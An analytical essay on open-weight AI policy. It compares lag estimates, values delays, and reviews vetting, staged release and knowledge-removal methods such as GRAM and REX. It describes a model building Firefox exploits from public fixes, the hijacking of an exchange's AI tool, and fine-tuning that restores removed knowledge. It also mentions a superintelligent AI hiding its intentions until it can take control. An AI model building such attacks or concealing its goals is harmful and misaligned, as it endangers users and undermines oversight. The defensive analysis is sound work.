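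People can also combine weaker models through orchestration, in which a coordinating program divides up a job, assigns the parts to different models and has them check one another's work. MAI-DxO does this with a simulated panel of doctors. The Japanese company Sakana, whose release Lawfare counts among the responses to the American government's order of June 2026, claims that its system matches the restricted models this way. That is a company's claim about its own product, but the method is plausible for tasks where a computer can check the result. If a model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts and the failures are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repetition does not help a model that always fails, so orchestration can make an unreliable ability reliable but is less likely to create one that none of the models has.

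Once several developers have an ability, the gate fails when any one of them publishes it. If five developers each have a 20 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that none does is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 11 per cent. This is one reason *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

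### Measuring the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

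When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in July, analysts said that it could narrow China's gap with the United States to "weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had already been selling access to the newer model for 12 days before releasing its weights, so Moonshot was only 52 days behind when those sales began.

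Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did about as well as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

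In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry presents Epoch AI's October estimate, which is based on an index of security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
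|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of security tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

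These figures differ partly because the two organisations measure to different dates. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Epoch AI counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 would have been four or five months behind, so the two organisations disagree less than their headline figures suggest. A lag measured to the current date grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, which is also why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month.

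The measured lag also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so results on well-known benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. Lags also tend to be longer on long tasks. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

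None of these methods cover unreleased models, so the leading laboratories' actual lead may be larger than these estimates. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get their best performance. Attackers with a particular target would try harder, and they could afford many attempts. A run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress.

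The lag for one dangerous ability can differ a lot from the average. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had come so close that restricting Mythos no longer mattered. That was premature, because GLM-5.3 was still two months away. AISI reported in December that the gap in hacking ability was broadly unchanged since its July estimate. People preparing defences should still plan for a lag at the short end of the range, because a defence that is ready too late may be useless, which is worse than wasting some money by finishing early.

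### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay is

harm avoided per month × months of delay + lasting benefit of defences built meanwhile

In the earlier example, a gate around the stronger model avoided $8 billion of harm a year. At that rate, a three-month delay is worth $2 billion, a six-month delay $4 billion, and a seven-month delay about $4.7 billion, before counting any lasting benefit. The gate also cost legitimate users $2 billion a year, so the net value of a six-month delay is $3 billion.

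The lasting benefit could be larger than that, though there is none if defenders do nothing with the six months. Suppose an ungated model would cause $10 billion of harm a year, and defenders use the time to make repairs that reduce this by 30 per cent for the next two years. If they wouldn't have made those repairs otherwise, the benefit is another $6 billion.

Even the $4 billion saving depends on people starting to adapt early. Suppose society needs 18 months to adapt to a new ability. If it starts when the closed model appears, a six-month gate leaves 12 dangerous months after publication and, at $8 billion a year, $8 billion of harm. If it waits until the weights are public, all 18 dangerous months remain, and the gate only postpones the full $12 billion of harm.

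In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner argues that trying to keep a fixed level of ability scarce for ever would be ineffective and invasive, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

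Developers can lengthen a buffer by holding back the weights for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example through uplift trials. Some of the work to do during the buffer uses AI, such as building better security tools, but much of it doesn't. Toner's examples include training the operators of power and water systems, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large attack.

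An experiment with GLM-5.3 exposes a weak point at the end of the buffer. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before Firefox users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model these fixes. It worked out the original flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Someone whose browser had not yet been updated could lose files and passwords just by loading a web page. Software makers could gain time by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

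Toner acknowledges that this strategy might not work. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, the necessary changes might be too slow, or a new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. In that last case there would be no buffer, since people would already have the weights. Orchestration is one technique that could improve public models in this way.

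### The cryptography findings

In early December 2026, news of weaknesses in cryptography prompted Raschka to calculate how far behind open models were. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

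*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), from the news site The Record, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use.

Two companies reached the result separately, so neither leaks nor distillation was necessary. A third laboratory with an equally strong model could probably do the same, and it might not tell anyone. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The announcement leaves out the method but still gives others a reason to look for it.

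Withholding the method still makes sense here because it hinders defenders much less than withholding details of an ordinary software flaw would. A programmer has to see a flaw to repair it, but a bank can move to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The main limit is how long the move takes. The measured lags of three to seven months start from the public release of a closed model, and these models were still unreleased. If one came out in March 2027, an open-weight model might match its general ability between June and October. Anthropic and OpenAI would have switched by then, but many organisations with old equipment probably wouldn't have.

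If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, defenders may already be unable to prevent some of the harm. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages could read them once the method became known, even if the standards had changed by then. Too few details are public for outsiders to judge how serious this is. Still, the case fits the view that a gate can only delay, and it is unusually favourable because the replacement standards already exist.

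### Whether governments could lengthen the lag

A national ban on publishing weights binds only developers in that country. On 3 December, Chinese developers had the best open-weight model, so an American ban would not have increased the overall lag. If China alone had banned publication, the best remaining model in Raschka's comparison would have been Ergo, and the lag would have grown from 93 days to 177. At $8 billion a year, the additional 84 days would be worth about $1.8 billion. This estimate assumes that the dangerous ability lags by as much as general ability, and that no one has kept a copy of the better Chinese model. The second assumption cannot hold once the model's weights are public, so a ban can lengthen the lag only for future models.

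In July, US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. That would do even less to stop attackers. It would affect law-abiding businesses, including those that use the models for defence, while criminals abroad could keep their copies.

Export controls have the same problem unless they apply to something people can't copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate, because training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of them. Toner thinks chip controls could realistically limit how many developers can train the strongest models, but couldn't stop somebody from running a finished model on eight chips in a basement. Chip controls could therefore delay the first open model with a given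 ability, but they wouldn't limit its copies once it was released. Just Security similarly expects export controls to gain time in some fields, but no longer to determine who leads in AI.

China has more influence over the lag than any other country because its developers publish the best open models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later. The draft would let Beijing hold back a future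 model, but it had not yet kept the best Chinese models in China.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions can gain a few months at most. They object to stricter enforcement because governments would have to license model releases and restrict even hosted access. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, even though enriched uranium is scarce. The closer precedent may be encryption software, which the US government once treated as a controlled export, opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

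That history counts against permanent controls much more than against short ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time, and Toner supports limited efforts to delay open releases. A delay of a few months can be worth billions on the figures above. But the value of a delay doesn't grow in proportion to the effort of enforcing it, because once controls have to reach every developer and every copy, each additional month takes more effort than the last.

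### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thinks open weights probably won't last, but he would wait for events to turn people against them rather than campaign for an early ban. He argues that people resist measures to prevent a disaster but demand strong action after one, so an early campaign would use up a great deal of goodwill and probably fail. He thinks advocates should save their influence for dangers where acting after the first disaster would be too late, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take control.

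Alexander doesn't put hacking in that category. He thinks criminals would do billions of dollars of damage, and the government would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He expects AI to make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might kill two, and the public reaction would lead to a ban before anyone could kill a whole town.

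He also gives the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack in the interval between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts are independent and happen at a steady rate, the chance of no attempt during the interval is

e^(−attempts per year × years)

| Attempts | Interval of two years | Interval of six months |
|---|---|---|
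| One every two years | 37% | 78% |
| Two a year | 2% | 37% |

The rates are invented, but they show how much the chance of no warning depends on speed. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which corresponds to moving down the table. Faster progress in AI corresponds to moving right. The chance of no warning is the same with two attempts a year and a six-month interval as with one attempt every two years and a two-year interval.

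An attempted attack may also fail to serve as a warning. Alexander takes comfort from a list of past bioterrorism incidents by non-state groups in which the median number of deaths is zero. But doubling a death toll of zero doesn't change it, so a typical attack could become twice as effective without anyone noticing. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used an AI model, which is hard when the model ran on a private computer.

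Alexander's other reply is that hacking alone would get people's attention. Events in October 2026 give this some support. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a month of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", followed by a theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. He still largely believed this, but admitted he was nervous and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability.

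People paid attention, but the US did not ban publishing weights, and Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. These events are an imperfect test of Alexander's prediction, because researchers had found the PHP flaws with closed models, and Binance's investigators described sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's own AI tools. Still, the events suggest that billions of dollars in losses may not lead to a ban when it is unclear whether open weights were to blame.

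A ban passed after an attack also leaves the model used in the attack in circulation, along with any better models published before the ban takes effect. If legislation takes a year and open models are five months behind closed ones, the public will by then have models stronger than today's best closed ones. Waiting is reasonable only if society can live permanently with the strongest model that is public when the ban takes effect. That seems likely for hacking, because people can repair software and restore systems from backups, but it is much less certain for biology.

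Governments can hold off on banning open weights and still prepare now. Hospitals can make backups and DNA companies can screen orders without restricting any model, so these measures don't provoke the opposition that Alexander wants to avoid. Officials can also work out in advance what a warning would look like. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major attack may happen and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it.

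## Arrangements between full openness and full closure

Governments have options between banning open weights and leaving every release to the developer. Most people never ask a model to build an exploit or to troubleshoot work with a dangerous virus. If developers could restrict only those abilities, users would keep most of the freedom the preference argument assumes they want, and the stakes argument would be much weaker. Current proposals try to do this by vetting users, releasing weights in stages, testing every strong model before release, or building open models without the dangerous knowledge.

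### Tiers for models and users

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) divides AI systems into three tiers. Models for learning would be deliberately limited in ability, and anyone could download them anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration, identity checks and usage records, all of which would get stricter as capability rises. The weaker models in this tier might still have open weights. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through hosted services or formal agreements, and nobody outside could download the weights.

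An assessor would judge each system on its capability, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. A system described as a homework helper would therefore move towards the frontier tier if it could run for long periods with authority over outside accounts. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, because developers who grade themselves face no outside check and legislatures are slow.

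The highest-tier rule is cautious, but it restricts a whole model because of one dangerous ability. A lawyer who wants the best model for contracts would need vetting because that model can also attack browsers. The scheme therefore satisfies the preference argument only for people whose work a lower-tier model does well enough.

It is also unclear how the top tier should change over time. If "frontier" means close to the best existing model, a model leaves the tier when better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous as before. If the boundary is a fixed level of danger, which Toh and Jain seem to prefer, nearly every leading model will eventually exceed it, and more and more ordinary work will require vetting.

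Anthropic's June 2026 release, Fable 5, avoided part of this problem by restricting certain requests instead of access to the whole model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. The lawyer could use the strongest model for contracts without applying for access. But the rerouting happens on Anthropic's servers, so this design can't work for a model that people download.

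So far, developers and governments have set the limits on access, not independent bodies. For example, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at first, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

### What vetting costs honest users

Suppose 10 million people apply to use a model, and 1,000 of them are malicious. If vetting catches 95 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the others, it stops 950 attackers and turns away about 200,000 legitimate users. Now suppose everyone can use the model freely except for one narrow capability, which 50,000 legitimate users need and all 1,000 attackers want. Vetting only the people who apply for that capability, with the same error rates, would still keep 950 attackers from using it but would turn away only 1,000 legitimate users.

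| | Vetting for the whole model | Vetting for one capability |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants | 9,999,000 | 50,000 |
| Attackers stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Attackers approved | 50 | 50 |
| Legitimate users rejected | about 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate users rejected per attacker stopped | about 210 | about 1 |
| Money for each check, from a $100 million budget | $10 | about $1,960 |

The ratio improves in the second case because 9.9 million people no longer have to apply while the attackers still do, not because the vetting is more accurate. If attackers were as rare among the 50,000 as among the 10 million, only about five would apply, and vetting would again reject about 210 honest people for each attacker it stopped. Narrow vetting is therefore efficient only if attackers need the restricted capability and can't do much harm with the rest of the model. Even if few attackers apply,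 it wrongly rejects 1,000 people instead of 200,000, and each of them loses one capability instead of the whole model.

A smaller pool also makes better checks affordable. Ten dollars pays for little more than an automated check of an identity document, while $1,960 could pay for a call to an employer and a proper appeal. Vetting also has to recognise repeat applicants. If an attacker could reapply under new names and had an independent 5 per cent chance of approval each time, ten applications would give a 40 per cent chance of being approved at least once.

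The 2 per cent whom vetting wrongly rejects are unlikely to be a random group. A university can vouch for its staff, but an independent researcher, or someone whose government issues unreliable documents, has less evidence to offer. Whoever does the vetting can also refuse people for reasons unrelated to safety. Narrow vetting limits that power, because rejected applicants can still use everything that doesn't require vetting.

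### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose making openness proportional to demonstrated safety, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Evaluators would first test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios. The developer would then make a safety case, a format used by Britain's AI Security Institute that sets out precise safety claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning connecting the two. If the case met common standards, the developer could publish the weights. If not, access would stay limited until better evidence or safeguards existed.

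Delaying a model's release for testing is worthwhile when the harm the testing is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the delay. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $10 billion of harm, and three months of outside testing would find it 60 per cent of the time. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $300 million, which justifies a delay that costs users $200 million. If the chance were only 3 per cent, waiting would prevent an expected loss of $180 million, and the developer should publish at once.

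One intermediate step is to let approved users download the weights. This is much riskier than letting them use a hosted model, because a single leak makes the weights public for good. If each approved user has an independent one in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1 per cent with 100 users. It is more than 99 per cent with the roughly 49,000 people approved in the narrow vetting example. Controlled downloads therefore suit a few laboratories and security firms, while larger groups need hosted access.

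Some open-weight developers accept the general approach. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* supports staged releases, safety testing and help for defenders. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company said the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. Before releasing the weights, Z.ai gave access first to vetted security partners and then to other users through a hosted service, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). People who wanted to run or change the model themselves had to wait for the weights. The release gave users all the freedom that the preference argument supports, but it ended the access restrictions that the stakes argument supports. Z.ai itself also decided when it had done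 enough. Under the proposal from Özcan and colleagues, outside evaluators would have a say in that decision, but in 2025 they had no commonly adopted standard to apply.

### The same tests for open and closed models

In the July 2026 reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

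Open and hosted models can take the same test but have different pass marks. In the earlier example, 1,000 attackers would each do $10 billion of damage if they succeeded. If society accepts an expected loss of $1 billion a year, each attacker's chance of success with an open model must be at most 0.01 per cent. If a gate on a hosted model stops 80 per cent of the attackers, the limit for each of the remaining 200 rises to 0.05 per cent. On these figures, the threshold for open models should be five times stricter.

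Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion without numbers. Under their framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after modifying it, not by how it behaves at release. They then place the model in one of three zones. A model is green if even modified copies pose an acceptable risk, and the developer publishes its weights. Developers stage or restrict the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one.

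The framework also accounts for how well society can withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable once defences improve. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review the total effect of successive releases, which partly addresses the worry that many small increases in risk add up.

The framework's main weakness is that its zones depend on a "holistic judgment", which the developer usually makes. It presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging, since Z.ai published the weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, wrote that Z.ai had released the same model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer can complete safety evaluations and still release a model with weak safeguards. The disagreement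 suggests that common tests need an outside judge.

A model's danger depends on who the attacker is, so Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they run the tests, as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then choose an attacker whom the model doesn't help.

Common testing fits the preference argument well when a model passes, because nobody has to apply for access. When a model fails, common testing keeps the weights from everyone who wanted them, including people with good reasons. It satisfies the stakes argument only as far as the tests can be trusted, and existing tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out.

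### Open models without the dangerous knowledge

A developer could publish even a very capable model if it lacked the few abilities that attackers need. The simplest method is data filtering, or removing documents on a dangerous subject before training. Users then need no vetting, and the model needs no trained refusals, which users may resent or remove. But this works only if the model doesn't regain the knowledge when people train it further, as they routinely do with open models.

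A model that never learned a subject can still be trained to refuse questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that this training was easier when researchers had removed only the relevant fragments of text from the model's training data, and harder when they had removed whole documents. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusals.

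Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, they also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much further training on medical text the model needed to match an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much as after filtering alone, and their smallest needed three times as much. General ability declined little, but ability in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, declined more.

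The trend with size is encouraging, but the amount of further training is still small, at about 0.01% of the original training by the researchers' figures. Leading models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the ones in this experiment, so the trend may not continue.

Filtering also deprives vaccine researchers of knowledge they need. Training a separate model for them would be very expensive, so Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put each sensitive subject in a removable module of one model. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. Deleting that module after training leaves a model much like one trained without the virology texts. With four modules, the developer can offer 16 combinations of abilities from one training run.

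The method, called GRAM, closely matched data filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the removed abilities fell further behind as the models grew. It did better than filtering when half the training texts had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. In that test, the filtered model performed as well on the forbidden subjects as a normal model 85 per cent of the way through its training, while the GRAM model performed only as well as one 60 per cent of the way through. A small amount of further training restored the removed abilities about as little as it did after filtering, though Roland and colleagues expect more training to restore them partly. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

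GRAM has to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for finished models that contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use a few of them at a time. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes those experts from the public version. Authorised users get the full version. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

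| Model | Original | Experts deleted | Trained further, then deleted | Deleted, then trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83% | 32% | 43% | 63% |
| Intern-S2 | 83% | 30% | 55% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 | 79% | 34% | 41% | 56% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth column, where the developer finishes training the model before deleting the experts. The best competing method on Qwen3.5 went from 44 to 78 per cent after the same training, so REX is an improvement. But people who download a model train it after the deletion, so the last column is the better guide to open release. In that column, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 regained more than half of the lost score, and Gemma 4 regained nearly half. The training used ordinary instruction data without life-science material and was not an attempt to restore the knowledge.

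Results for specialised models are also mixed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected other tasks, and this effect grew with model size. However, modest further training on relevant data removed the effect.

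Removal works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of specialised facts that few people need. Hacking is harder to separate because attackers and defenders use much the same skills, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists this overlap among the unsolved problems. Removing hacking knowledge from Gemma 4 with REX initially cut its score on a school mathematics test from 71 to 54 per cent, though further training recovered most of the loss. A model that programs well may also work out attacks it was never taught. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model may still be able to use dangerous information that somebody gives it, so they recommend filtering as one of several layers of defence.

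Where removal lasts, it comes closest to reconciling the two arguments. Ordinary users can run and change the model as they like, while the 50,000 specialists apply for a hosted version with the missing part restored. People in neighbouring fields lose most. Most of the general knowledge that REX removed along with hazardous biology was in biology and health, so a doctor might get a slightly worse model without learning why. Developers choose what to remove during training, and outsiders can't easily check those choices unless they can also test the full version.

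### When one capable developer declines

None of these designs works fully if a capable developer doesn't take part, because attackers need only one open model that is good enough. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of its R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure that danger, but the two companies applied very different standards.

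If one developer refuses to take part and releases an open model, vetting users for access tiers becomes nearly pointless for any ability that model provides. Honest users would still fill in forms and wait for approval, while attackers would download the open model. A staged release loses less, because repairs that defenders have already made remain useful even if a competitor ends their head start early.

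Anyone can test published weights without the developer's cooperation, as the American government's testing body did with GLM-5.3. But the weights are already public by then, so testers can only warn people about what they find. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

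Removing dangerous knowledge is the easiest of these measures for a developer to adopt alone. The developer can still publish a model that nearly all its customers find as useful as before, whereas a company that withholds its weights may lose those customers to a competitor. However, removing the knowledge from one developer's model doesn't protect anyone from a competitor's model.

Participation matters most from the developers with the strongest open models, and most of them are Chinese. Z.ai helped write the November framework, and REX comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Chinese developers are not simply refusing to take part. But less than three months before the framework, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat. Under the framework, Z.ai would still decide which zone its next model belongs in.
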